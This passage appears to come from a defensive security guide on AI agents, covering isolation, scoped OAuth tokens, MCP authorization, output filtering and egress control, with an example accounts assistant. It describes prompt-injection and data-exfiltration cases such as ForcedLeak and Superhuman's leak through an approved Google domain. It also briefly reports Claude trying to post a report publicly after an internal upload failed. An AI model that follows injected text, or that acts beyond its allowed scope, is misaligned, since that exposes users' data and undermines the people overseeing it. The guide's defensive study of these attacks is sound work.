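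Stricter separation is therefore worth some loss of convenience. In tests that mixed different kinds of work in one memory, hostile text from one kind of work influenced another in four of the five systems. This is a reason to give each role its own memory store. McKerchar recommends treating every write to memory as a security event. An accounts assistant may not need writable memory at all, since the accounting system already holds the facts that should persist.

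### The border between one agent and another

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) was an early design for isolating parts of an agent from each other, built for assistants with third-party apps. At the time, such assistants typically put every app's instructions and data into one shared context. In a demonstration, a ride-hailing app used that shared context to make the assistant add $10 to a rival's fare. Harm could also occur without an attacker, as when a travel app received the medical history that the user had given to a health app.

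IsolateGPT runs each app in a separate compartment with its own instance of the language model. A central hub passes requests between compartments in a fixed format and asks the user before one app gets help or data from another. Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks using GPT-4, and 20.2% succeeded without isolation. Under IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission request, which always included a warning, and an attack could succeed only if the user agreed. IsolateGPT completed the benchmark tasks as well as the version without isolation, and about three-quarters of requests took less than 30% longer than they did in that version.

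The experiment did not measure how often people would have agreed. Claude Code testers approved most of the dangerous commands, which suggests that some people would have, although the requests the testers saw may not have carried such a warning.

A more recent test removed the user from the decision. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, divided an email assistant into a reader, which could only store a summary, and an actor, which could send email but never received the original messages. They started with 22,899 known attacks on email assistants, of which 649 succeeded against a single agent using GPT-5 mini. They then ran those 649 against three other designs:

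| Design | Successful attacks out of 649 |
|---|---|
| One agent that first writes a structured summary | 92 (14.18%) |
| Reader and actor, free-form summary | 2 (0.31%) |
| Reader and actor, structured summary | 0 |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit because Cheng and Tsao chose attacks that had already succeeded once, and some would probably have failed on a second run against the same single agent. But even if all 22,899 attacks had been equally likely to succeed, rerunning the 649 against that agent should have produced about 18 successes, so two is still a clear improvement.

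The result is less certain against a determined attacker. Injected content still reached 63.7% of the structured summaries because their fields allowed free text. That content did not make the actor send anything in this test, but Cheng and Tsao did not try attacks designed to survive the summary.

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) prevent free text in untrusted data from reaching the agent that acts. The agent may receive only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. Their shopping agent, for instance, does not see product reviews. A separate model reads each review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. No injection succeeded in their three case studies. However, they do not try to stop attacks that use false information, and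 a fake review can still earn a score of 10.

### Dividing the accounts assistant

The Five Eyes agencies suggest separating duties into roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", but do not define them. A natural reading is that an orchestrator assigns work, a reader takes in outside information and an actuator makes changes. The accounts assistant could follow that division:

1. The orchestrator, which can be ordinary software, starts a fresh reader for each supplier email.
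2. The reader fills in a form with four fields: a supplier from the approved list, an invoice number, an amount and a due date. It has no other tools and no route to the accounting system.
3. Software outside the reader rejects any form with a missing field, an extra field or a value in the wrong format. An invoice number has to be a short code, since a long text field could carry an instruction.
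4. The payer, which is the actuator here, takes the supplier's account number from the ledger and schedules the payment. It never receives the email, and it cannot edit supplier records.

The payer accepts only a fixed form, so ordinary software can do its job without a language model. No text on the form can then make it do anything else.

The table compares what a hostile email could cause if no permission policy were working:

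| Result | One assistant | Reader and payer |
|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank details | Possible | Blocked |
| Pay an account that is not on file | Possible | Blocked |
| Send other suppliers' invoices to an outsider | Possible | Blocked |
| Pay a real supplier the wrong amount | Possible | Possible |
| Leave out a genuine invoice | Possible | Possible |

The fraudulent request for new bank details now fails because the form has no field for an account number. Adding one for convenience would make the attack possible again. The finance team itself has to handle changes to bank details and unusual questions from suppliers.

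A false entry in the correct format can still cost money. Suppose a supplier's invoice is for £1,200, but text in the email makes the reader enter £4,200. The format is valid, so the payer overpays the supplier by £3,000. As with a false invoice, only the supplier gains, and the payer can catch the error only by checking the amount against the company's own order.

### No more than two dangerous capabilities

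Meta's Agents Rule of Two can guide where to put isolation boundaries. Under this rule, no agent should combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive access and the power to act or communicate in one session. Its name comes from an older rule for the Chromium browser. According to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, that rule dates from 2019 and lets programmers combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

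Meta shows three ways to apply its rule to an email assistant. The assistant can read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or send messages only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change its combination of capabilities during a session. For example, it could do web research, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

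McKerchar objects that the agents people want usually need all three, because they are meant to read private data, understand messages from outside and act on them. McKerchar adds that pilot projects fail when companies restrict agents too much. Meta concedes that some popular uses, such as background processes where nobody is available to approve actions, do not fit the rule easily. UT Austin offers a practical answer for narrower tasks, such as reviewing a stranger's code. The agent has to read untrusted text, so the user should remove its access to secrets or to the network instead.

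Splitting the agent preserves more of its usefulness. The accounts system still has all three capabilities, but the reader cannot pay and the payer cannot read mail. This satisfies the rule only if the form is too restricted to contain instructions. If the reader could add a free-text note for a payer that uses a language model, the payer would be processing untrustworthy input too.

Meta treats a new session with a fresh context as a clean start, but an agent that loads saved memories may carry over text from a stranger's email. The agent that makes payments should therefore not share memory with the agent that reads email.

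Some work cannot be divided this way. An agent that negotiates prices by email and then amends the contract has to understand the other side's arguments before it acts, and those arguments don't fit in a short form. Meta's rule requires human approval or another reliable check before such an agent changes the contract.

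## Managing keys, tokens and agent identity

Splitting the accounts assistant into a reader and a payer still leaves the payer with a credential for the accounting system. Anyone who copies that credential can call the accounting system from their own computer, bypassing the form, the permission policy and the sandbox. A company therefore has to protect credentials from theft and make sure that a stolen one is of little use.

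### How agents usually get their keys

Companies rushing to deploy agents are repeating mistakes that identity specialists have fought for decades, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The worst place for a key is somewhere the model can read it, because a model can repeat anything in its prompt and an injected instruction can make it reveal the key. Developers put keys in prompts, and NIST also lists configuration files, markdown files and logs among the places where keys are left unprotected. In the July test of AI browsers, one web page got all six to hand over login details. An agent may also find an orphaned credential, one that its owner has forgotten, and use it to gain access that nobody meant to give it.

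When several agents share one key, the systems they use can't tell them apart. If the reader and the payer share a key, the accounting system has to give the reader the right to pay. The company also can't cancel one agent's access without cancelling the other's.

Many of these keys last for months. An API key is a fixed string that a program sends with each request, and it typically gives access to a whole service until somebody cancels it. Anyone who has a copy can use it, so it doesn't prove who is calling.

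The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's login. The agent then has all the employee's rights, and the accounting system records everything it does as the employee's work. If a supplier's bank details are changed from the login of Dana, a member of the finance team, the company cannot easily show whether Dana or the agent changed them. NIST considers this problem especially serious in finance and health care, where an organisation may have to prove who authorised a transaction.

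Some tasks need no credential. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent works without the user's login. An agent in this mode can look up a public price but cannot pay an invoice.

### From a login to a ten-minute token

OAuth lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password. An authorisation server checks who is asking and issues an access token, a string that a service accepts as proof of permission. For one supplier payment, the arrangement could work like this:

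1. The company gives the payer its own identity, separate from the reader's and from any employee's.
2. Dana signs in and asks the assistant to pay an invoice for £1,200. This delegates one of Dana's rights to the payer, for one invoice.
3. The authorisation server verifies Dana and the payer, then issues a token that works only at the payment service and only for ten minutes.
4. The payer produces a tool call containing the invoice number. The call contains no token.
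5. A credential broker, which is ordinary software outside the model, attaches the token and sends the call to the payment service.
6. The payment service checks the token and schedules the payment.
7. The token expires, or the company revokes it sooner.

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates and listing it in a central registry. They say services should refuse any key that is not in the registry. They also recommend regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running, which should reveal any that somebody started and forgot.

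In the third step, the token's rights should satisfy

$$
\text{rights}_{\text{token}} \subseteq \text{rights}_{\text{user}} \cap \text{rights}_{\text{agent}} \cap \text{needs}_{\text{task}}
$$

Dana may edit supplier records, but the payer may not, so no token the payer receives can include that right. Likewise, an intern who may not pay suppliers cannot have the payer do it for them. An agent that uses Dana's own login has all of Dana's rights, and the other two terms no longer limit it.

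The broker keeps the token out of the model's context, so no email can make the model reveal it. This works only if the agent cannot read the broker's memory or files. Project Navi, a company that responded to a NIST consultation, proposes putting the untrusted coding agent, a hardened broker and a privileged program called the runner in three separate containers.

A broker could still leak the token if it attached it to any request the agent made and a prompt injection made the agent call the attacker's server. The broker should therefore send each token only to the address that the company has set for that service. The broker also becomes a valuable target because it handles credentials for many agents.

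### The standards behind the token

Published internet standards, numbered with the prefix RFC, cover most of these steps. RFC 8693 defines token exchange, in which a program gives the authorisation server one token and receives another. Here the broker submits proof of Dana's login and of the payer's identity. The new token can name only Dana, which is called impersonation and doesn't show the payment service that an agent is involved. It can also name Dana as the user and the payer as the actor, which is called delegation. A company that wants to know which agent did what has to choose delegation. It also has to configure the server to reduce the rights, since the exchange alone doesn't guarantee that the new token allows less than the old one.

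RFC 8707 lets a program specify which service it wants a token for. The authorisation server can then name that service in the token as its audience, and every other service should refuse the token. Without this check, a compromised calendar tool could take the token it receives and use it at the payment service.

An ordinary token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. RFC 9449, called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), ties a token to one holder. The broker creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each request, the broker signs a statement containing the time, the address and a fingerprint of the token. A thief who has copied the token but not the private key cannot produce that signature. However, the signature does not cover the body of the request, so it cannot be used to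 detect a change to a payment amount there.

Mutual TLS can do a similar job. TLS encrypts connections to secure websites, and normally only the website presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the caller presents one too, and the authorisation server can tie a token to the caller's certificate. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend mutual TLS for all calls between agents and from agents to services.

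The payer still needs a way to prove its identity before it has any certificate. Storing a secret for this would again leave a key in a file. Workload identity avoids this by having the platform confirm the program's identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes using SPIFFE, among other standards. SPIFFE is a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs. Its companion software, SPIRE, checks properties such as which machine and account a program is running under before issuing it a short-lived certificate.

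### One payment by the accounts assistant

At nine o'clock Dana asks the assistant to pay invoice 2093. The token for that payment could contain the following:

| Field | Content | What the payment service refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's authorisation server | A token from any other issuer |
| User | Dana, finance team | A user with no right to pay suppliers |
| Agent | The payer | An agent with no right to act for Dana |
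| Service | Payment service | A token issued for the mail server |
| Permission | Schedule a payment | A change to a supplier's record |
| Limit | Invoice 2093, up to £1,200 | Another invoice or a larger sum |
| Validity | 09:00 to 09:10 | A request at 09:11 |
| Holder | Fingerprint of the broker's key | A request without a matching signature |

A traditional OAuth permission, called a scope, is usually a broad label such as "payments" and can't specify an invoice number or amount. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that allows more detailed permissions. The payment service has to enforce those details itself, and it should accept each invoice only once, because nothing in the table prevents a second payment at 09:05.

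The limit is also only as reliable as its source, so the authorisation server should take the amount from the company's own order, not the reader's form.

A thief who copied this token at 09:04 would have six minutes to use it, would also need the broker's private key, and could at most schedule a £1,200 payment to a supplier already on file. With Dana's password, the thief could change the supplier's bank details.

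### How long a stolen credential works

A thief can use a credential until it expires or until somebody revokes it, whichever comes first:

$$
t_{\text{usable}}=\min(t_{\text{expiry}},\ t_{\text{revocation}})
$$

A ten-minute token stolen at the moment of issue expires after ten minutes, even if nobody notices the theft. A 90-day key stolen on its first day works 12,960 times as long if nobody notices, and 1,728 times as long if the company notices after 12 days and cancels it.

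Short token lifetimes also make up for a weakness in revocation. Many services check a token's signature themselves instead of asking the authorisation server each time, so they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

These ratios measure time, not damage. A script making one request per second can make 600 in ten minutes, enough to copy many records. For payments, the limit on the amount protects the company more than the expiry time does.

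Short-lived access tokens also give little protection if a refresh token is stored with them. A refresh token is a longer-lived credential that a program uses to get new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again. One defence is rotation, in which the authorisation server replaces the refresh token each time a program uses it. If a thief and the real program both use the same token, the server detects the reuse and can cancel access.

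Recurring and unattended jobs are hard to fit into this pattern. The Frontier Model Forum considers it promising to grant permissions for one task and revoke them immediately afterwards, but warns that this makes agents less useful for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. An overnight payment run is also difficult because Dana is not there to sign in. The company would have to give the broker a standing permission to obtain short-lived tokens and protect that permission as carefully as any long-lived key.

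### The theft of Drift's tokens

The Drift theft of August 2025 shows what an attacker can do with an AI product's tokens. Drift is Salesloft's AI chat agent for talking to visitors on business websites. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, so Drift held OAuth tokens for their Salesforce accounts.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export data from Salesforce customers between 8 August and at least 18 August 2025. Google's researchers said more than 700 organisations may have been affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known export.

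The attacker used tokens stolen from Drift to query Salesforce directly. This required no prompt injection, so better training of the chatbot's model would not have helped. Salesloft later said that the security firm Mandiant had traced the intrusion to Salesloft's GitHub account, which the attacker had access to between March and June. The attacker then reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens there.

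One theft can also lead to others. According to Google, the attacker searched the exported records for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. Customers often pasted such secrets into support requests, which were stored in Salesforce.

Shorter-lived access tokens alone might not have helped much, because a thief who also holds refresh tokens can keep getting new access tokens. Tying the tokens to a private key would have helped if Salesloft had kept that key out of the attacker's reach. Narrower permissions seem more dependable, since a chatbot that records sales enquiries has little need to export a company's support cases.

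### What the MCP specification requires

The rules for connecting agents to tools have become stricter since then. The current revision of MCP went live on 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, still described it as current in September.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) uses OAuth 2.1, a draft update of the OAuth standard. The agent's application acts as the OAuth client, the tool server accepts tokens, and a separate authorisation server issues them. Every token request must name the tool server the token is for, and the tool server must reject tokens issued for any other recipient.

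A tool server must also never pass its token on to another service. If the accounting tool needs to call a bank, it must get a separate token for the bank. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says that a token is bound to one service only if the authorisation server supports this, but that clients must always request it. WorkOS writes that the requirement to name the service dates from June 2025, and that people still often leave out both the name and the server's check.

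The July revision also requires a client to compare the issuer named in an authorisation response with the one it expected (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This guards against a mix-up attack, in which a malicious authorisation server tricks the client into sending it a code or token issued by a legitimate server. Clients must also keep separate credentials for each authorisation server.

Several gaps remain:

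- Authorisation is optional, so a tool server that asks for no token at all can still comply with MCP.
- The rules cover servers reached over HTTP. A server that communicates with the agent directly on the same computer should take its credentials from the environment, which often means settings that a coding agent's own shell can read.
- Authorisation servers "should" issue short-lived tokens, but the specification sets no maximum. They "must" rotate refresh tokens only for public clients, which are programs that cannot keep a secret.
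- The token travels as a bearer token. The core rules tie it to one service but not to one holder.

Permissions can also build up during a session. When a tool server refuses a call because the token lacks a permission, the client should request a new token that covers the missing permission and everything it requested before. This saves the user from repeated requests, but an agent that starts by reading invoices and later pays one ends up with a token for both. Using separate clients for reading and paying prevents this. If a prompt injection caused the refused call, the user may be asked to approve the permission the attacker needs.

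Large organisations can avoid many of these requests. Anthropic describes a system in which an administrator authorises a connector once and employees get access through their existing groups when they first log in. This is convenient and gives the company central control, but an employee's agent may then have access to systems that its current task doesn't need.

The new rules improve how a client authenticates to a server, but Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* argues that agent identity, delegation, permission for each request and audit remain outside the specification. Tigera sells security software, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps, but its list fits the payment example. MCP provides for the token's service and permission fields, but the company itself has to make sure the token names the payer as Dana's agent and limits the payment to £1,200.

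### What NIST has published

NIST has so far produced advice and questions about agent identity, but no standard. Booth and colleagues began this work in February 2026 with a draft concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). They asked, among other things, whether an agent's identity should last only as long as its task, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to define least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. The project covers agents inside organisations but, for now, not external agents from untrusted sources.

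Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. A group of identity specialists at the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that agents need detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing.

NIST followed the August post on common mistakes with a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on 27 October. In mid-November, the NCCoE's page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as soliciting comments. The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". By then the NCCoE had released a summary of the responses and an online collection of resources. It plans to finish with a practice guide based on working examples.

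General advice on tokens is further along. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting them. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that the guidelines cover how US agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. They are not specific to agents, but they cover access by software as well as logins by people.

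Specialists disagree about how well existing standards suit agents. The Frontier Model Forum says that OAuth and similar systems assume predictable software and a single authenticated party. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* adds that an agent may act for several people within one task and hand parts of it to other agents. NIST agrees that the standards will have to evolve, but says that organisations can already issue narrow tokens for one service. Both views are reasonable, and the fit depends on the agent. Existing standards suit the payer well because it does one predictable job for one user at a time, but they suit a general assistant much less well because it decides as it goes which systems it needs.

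### What a valid token cannot prove

These checks establish who is calling and with what permission, but not why the agent made the call. Suppose the company had allowed the original, undivided accounts assistant to edit supplier records for Dana. If the fraudulent email fooled the model, the broker would still attach a valid token, and every field in it would pass the accounting system's checks.

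To strengthen proof of identity, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a fresh cryptographic proof before each privileged call, and attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. An assistant hijacked by prompt injection would still pass both checks, because the injection changes the text the model reads without changing its code.

A narrow token still limits what a hijacked assistant can do, as long as the model doesn't decide which tokens it gets. If the assistant could get any token by describing its task, a hijacked assistant would describe the attacker's task instead. The authorisation server should decide which tokens to issue based on Dana's request and the company's permission policy. Asking Dana to approve every token would be a poor substitute, because people who get frequent requests start approving them out of habit.

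An agent also shouldn't be able to ask Dana for a password. MCP has a feature called elicitation that lets users supply missing information during a task, and NIST points out that someone could misuse it to collect credentials. MCP's own guidance warns against using it for sensitive information.

The company can leave permission to change bank details out of every token an agent can obtain. The accounting system would then accept such a change only from a member of staff who signs in with a credential that no agent can use.

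## Filtering what an agent sends out

The accounts assistant may have no token to edit bank details, but it still has to answer suppliers and schedule payments, and it can do harm through either using valid credentials. Output filters are the last checks on what the model produces before a person reads its text, a downstream system acts on a tool call, or an outside server receives data.

Each of these three outputs needs its own filter. Google had stopped Gemini from leaking data through displayed images, but Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* reports that this defence did not apply when Gemini fetched a web page. Hostile text could make the browsing tool send a user's saved details and location to an attacker. Google has since fixed the flaw. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend controls at every point where information enters or leaves a system.

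### Text shown to a person

Assistants often write their answers in Markdown or HTML, which software turns into formatted text, links and images. To display an image, the reader's browser requests it from the address in the answer, and the server receives the whole address, including anything after the site's name. If an attacker gets the model to write an image address that points to the attacker's server and contains an invoice total, the browser sends the attacker that total as soon as the answer appears.

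A link can leak data when somebody clicks it, even if nobody intended harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a user who asks where to buy a car and gets a link to a search page for London. Opening the link reveals where the user lives to the car site. PromptArmor warned in February 2026 that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch links automatically to show a preview, so a link can leak data as soon as an agent posts it, before anyone clicks it.

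One remedy is to remove active content, meaning anything the reader's software would fetch or run. Google blocks images from outside addresses in Gemini. It also checks links with Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites, but this can miss a site that an attacker has just set up. Developers can turn off link previews for messages their apps post to Slack (Willison, 2024). The accounts assistant could write to suppliers in plain text, but many email programs turn a web address into a link even in plain text, so the filter should delete web addresses too.

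The other remedy is to restrict the addresses from which the browser can load material. A web page can do this with a content security policy, which lists the approved sources of images and other material. This fails if an attacker can collect data at an approved address. In January 2026, a hostile email made the assistant in Superhuman, an email program, send the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's Google Form. According to Willison (2026), Superhuman's policy allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts forms, which store whatever they receive. Reddy and Gujral describe how EchoLeak also sent data out through an approved address.

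### Arguments passed to a downstream system

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, uses the term "improper output handling" for passing a model's output to other software without adequate checks. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* points out that whoever influences the prompt can influence the output, so an unchecked output gives that person indirect access to the software that receives it. A command line may run the output as a command, a browser may run it as a script, and a database may run it as SQL.

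OWASP's general remedy is to treat the model like any other user and validate what it submits. For a tool call, validation can start with a typed schema, which defines the fields and the kind of value each may hold. The schema for the assistant's payment tool might look like this:

```
schedule_payment
  supplier    one of the approved supplier codes
  invoice     four to eight digits
  amount      a positive number with at most two decimal places
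  currency    GBP
  no other fields
```

The supplier and currency fields accept only values from a list, which is stricter than requiring a type. Software rejects any call that doesn't fit, so a sentence cannot pass as an invoice number, and there is no field for a bank account.

The payment tool then has to look up the invoice. A parameterised query keeps the database from running the model's output as code:

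```
SELECT amount, due_date FROM invoices WHERE number = ?
```

The question mark is a placeholder for the invoice number, as in the defence against SQL injection. A placeholder doesn't help if the model writes the whole query, because the command itself can be harmful. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a chat feature that generates SQL to delete every table, and the database deletes them. The company should give the model a few fixed queries to choose from, or at least a read-only database account.

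Agent output shown in a browser needs encoding. Before the browser displays the text, software replaces the characters that mark the start of a script with codes for displaying those characters, so the browser shows the script as text instead of running it. OWASP stresses that the encoding has to suit the destination, since text that is harmless in a web page may be dangerous in a database command.

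If an email says "wire them their balance", a model has to turn that sentence into an amount, which can be valid but still wrong. O'Reilly's article on agent security allows a model to do this if ordinary software then checks the amount against the company's own records.

### Data sent to an outside address

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured how often reviewing only the answer shown to the user would miss a leak. They put a secret in an agent's context and asked it to summarise web pages that contained hostile text. Data reached the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs. In 95% of those runs, the answer looked harmless because the leak happened in a tool call.

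Egress control checks outgoing requests. The simplest form is an allow list, where software blocks requests to any domain that isn't on an approved list. Lan and colleagues tested several defences against one version of the attack, with 30 runs each. An allow list of four domains blocked every attempt. Data still left in 67% of runs with a warning in the system prompt, and marking the page as untrusted made no difference.

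The experiment used one small model and fixed attacks, and the attacker's domain was deliberately one that no sensible allow list would include. It confirms that an allow list blocks unlisted domains, but it did not test attacks routed through an approved domain.

In September 2025, researchers at the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. They put hostile text in a sales enquiry form. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, it sent customer data to a domain on Salesforce's trusted list. The domain had expired, and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars, O'Reilly reports. A company therefore has to check regularly who owns the domains on its list.

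Redirects create a similar gap because an approved site may forward a request elsewhere, so the software should check every address in the chain. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows that Codex users can restrict both the domains their agent contacts and the HTTP methods it uses, such as fetching a page or submitting data. Allowing only fetches is safer, but an agent can still send data out in the address it fetches.

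Data-loss prevention (DLP) checks the content of a message instead of its destination. It may look for text formatted like a card number, words such as "password" or a confidentiality label. Microsoft also lets organisations apply it earlier, by stopping Copilot from summarising files with certain labels. ASD's ACSC and its partners want DLP tuned to the behaviour of agents, but give no settings.

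Some DLP filters look for random-looking strings, because keys and passwords often are random. They measure a string's Shannon entropy:

$$
H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c
$$

Here $p_c$ is the fraction of the string's characters that are $c$. A string of one repeated character scores 0, and a long random key scores high. Lan and colleagues set their filter to block values above 4.0. The sample key in their paper scores about 3.8, so the filter would have let it through.

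Rewording defeats pattern matching, because a filter that searches for "£1,200" will miss "twelve hundred pounds". Splitting data across several requests also makes each one look less suspicious. In tests by Lan and colleagues, splitting reduced the share of runs in which the first request contained sensitive data, by their measure, from 97% to 26%. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper reports an even lower share for the first three requests together, which is impossible under its own definition. Splitting also made the attack less reliable. Lan and colleagues suggest limiting the number of requests per session and examining them together.

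### OpenAI's link check

An agent that browses the web cannot work from a short list of approved sites. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that strict lists cause frequent warnings, which teach people to click through them. OpenAI therefore checks whether the exact address was already public, and does not try to judge whether the site is reputable:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records the public addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
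2. When an agent is about to load a page or image automatically, software looks for the full address in that index.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it.
4. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

If a supplier's public price list is in the index, the agent can open it freely. If hostile text makes the agent add a customer's name to the end of the address, the new address almost certainly won't be in the index, because the crawler never had that name. The check works without a list of secrets or any way to recognise the name.

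OpenAI calls this mechanism Safe Url in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) and says it can show users the information a request would transmit before they decide. It covers navigation in the Atlas browser as well as searches and navigation in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks. One drawback is that users have to confirm every link on sites that ask OpenAI not to catalogue them.

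OpenAI claims only that the check stops an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address it fetches. The page at that address may still be false, manipulative or full of hostile instructions. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the check a significant improvement, but notes that an agent's choice among public addresses can still reveal small amounts of information. OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this too. Each product team also has to adopt the check, and an earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps.

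Users who want stricter protection can turn on Lockdown Mode, which limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, turning it on disables Deep Research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis, and may make search results out of date. The setting does not affect Codex's network access, and OpenAI does not guarantee that it prevents every leak. Connected apps can still leak data, for example, so OpenAI advises administrators not to let an app write anything unless they can confirm that an attacker could not see the result.

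### One reply and one payment

Suppose a supplier's email asks when the company will pay invoice 2093, for £1,200. Hostile text in the email makes the accounts assistant add another supplier's invoice to its reply, along with an image from an outside address. The assistant also schedules the payment, correctly. The filters would handle the two outputs as follows:

| Output | Filter | What it examines | Decision |
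|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Recipient list | The address the reply goes to | Passes, because the address is on file |
| Reply | Sanitiser | Images, links and formatting | Deletes the image and keeps the plain text |
| Reply | DLP | Invoice and account numbers | Finds another supplier's invoice number and holds the reply for the finance team |
| Payment | Schema | Fields, formats and allowed values | Passes |
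| Payment | Record check | The invoice and amount, against the company's order | Passes at £1,200, but would refuse £4,200 |
| Payment | Egress list | The service that receives the call | Passes, because it is the company's payment service |

The recipient list follows a suggestion by the Frontier Model Forum to allow outgoing email only to approved recipients. The list would block a reply to a stranger, but here the attacker is writing from an approved address.

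The DLP filter catches the reply only because it contains the invoice number. If the assistant had written that a competitor charges about a fifth less, the filter would have found nothing to match. A template would be safer. The model would choose "payment date" from a short list of replies, and ordinary software would fill in the invoice number and date from the ledger. This would prevent the model from putting another supplier's prices into the message, but the finance team would have to answer any question that no template covers.

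### Missed leaks and blocked work

A classifier can recognise a leak that no rule describes, but its decisions are less predictable than a deterministic filter's. Few public measurements allow a comparison. Anthropic's tests of the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode are the most useful, because they report both missed leaks and blocked work.

Anthropic's classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions the first flags and can let them through. Anthropic tested both on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 10,000 real actions by its staff.

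| Filter | Leaks missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Allow list, in the *Silent Egress* test | 0 of 30 runs | Not measured |
| Classifier, first stage only | 1.8% | 8.5% |
| Classifier, both stages | 5.7% | 0.4% |

At these rates, the second stage reduces wrongly blocked actions from 850 to 40 in 10,000, but it also lets through another 39 of every 1,000 leak attempts. A company that handles medical records might prefer the first stage alone, although its staff may switch the filter off if it wrongly blocks one in every dozen actions.

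Lan and colleagues report a false-positive rate of zero for the allow list, but this figure comes from a much easier test. It means that the agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 visits to harmless pages. Lan and colleagues did not measure how often the list would block a site that an employee needed.

Their results for two DLP filters are also hard to use. Neither filter let any data out, but the agent also made fewer attempts to send it. It tried in every run without a defence, in 23% of runs with the keyword filter, and in none with the entropy filter. A filter outside the model acts only after the model has decided to send something, so something else in the set-up probably reduced the number of attempts.

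Anthropic has since tested its classifier against attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety evaluation company. The attacks included data leaks and other harmful actions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test with worse results, in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. That test was not specifically about leaks, and a second-hand summary is weak evidence, but the gap suggests that a classifier's error rate depends heavily on the task.

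The two kinds of filter can work together. Claude Code now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted before the classifier decides. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets outside, even if the user asks, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. These checks also help prevent accidental leaks. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked it.

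### Harmful requests in the correct form

If a fraudster has already changed a supplier's account number in the ledger, the payment for invoice 2093 will pass every filter in the example. The supplier, invoice and amount are all genuine, and the call goes to the right service. A classifier would not flag the call either, because it is identical to a legitimate one.

OpenAI compares this to customer service, where a company expects some callers to deceive its staff into giving refunds. The company trains its staff, but also uses software to limit how much they can refund to one customer. Similarly, the daily payment limit and the telephone check on new account numbers limit the harm the accounts assistant can do if it is deceived.

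## Logs that can support an investigation

If a fraudster has changed a supplier's account number in the ledger, the company may first learn of it when the supplier calls to ask why nobody has paid invoice 2093. The company then has to find out how the number changed and whether other suppliers' numbers were changed too. How much it can find out depends on what its software recorded at the time.

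Most agent software keeps a log for debugging, so the log may contain only a sample of events, overwrite old entries after a few days and be editable by any engineer. A log that can serve as evidence, often called forensic-grade, has to cover every consequential action and tie each one to a time and an identity. Somebody who doesn't trust the company's staff must also be able to check that nobody has altered it.

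### The record of one change

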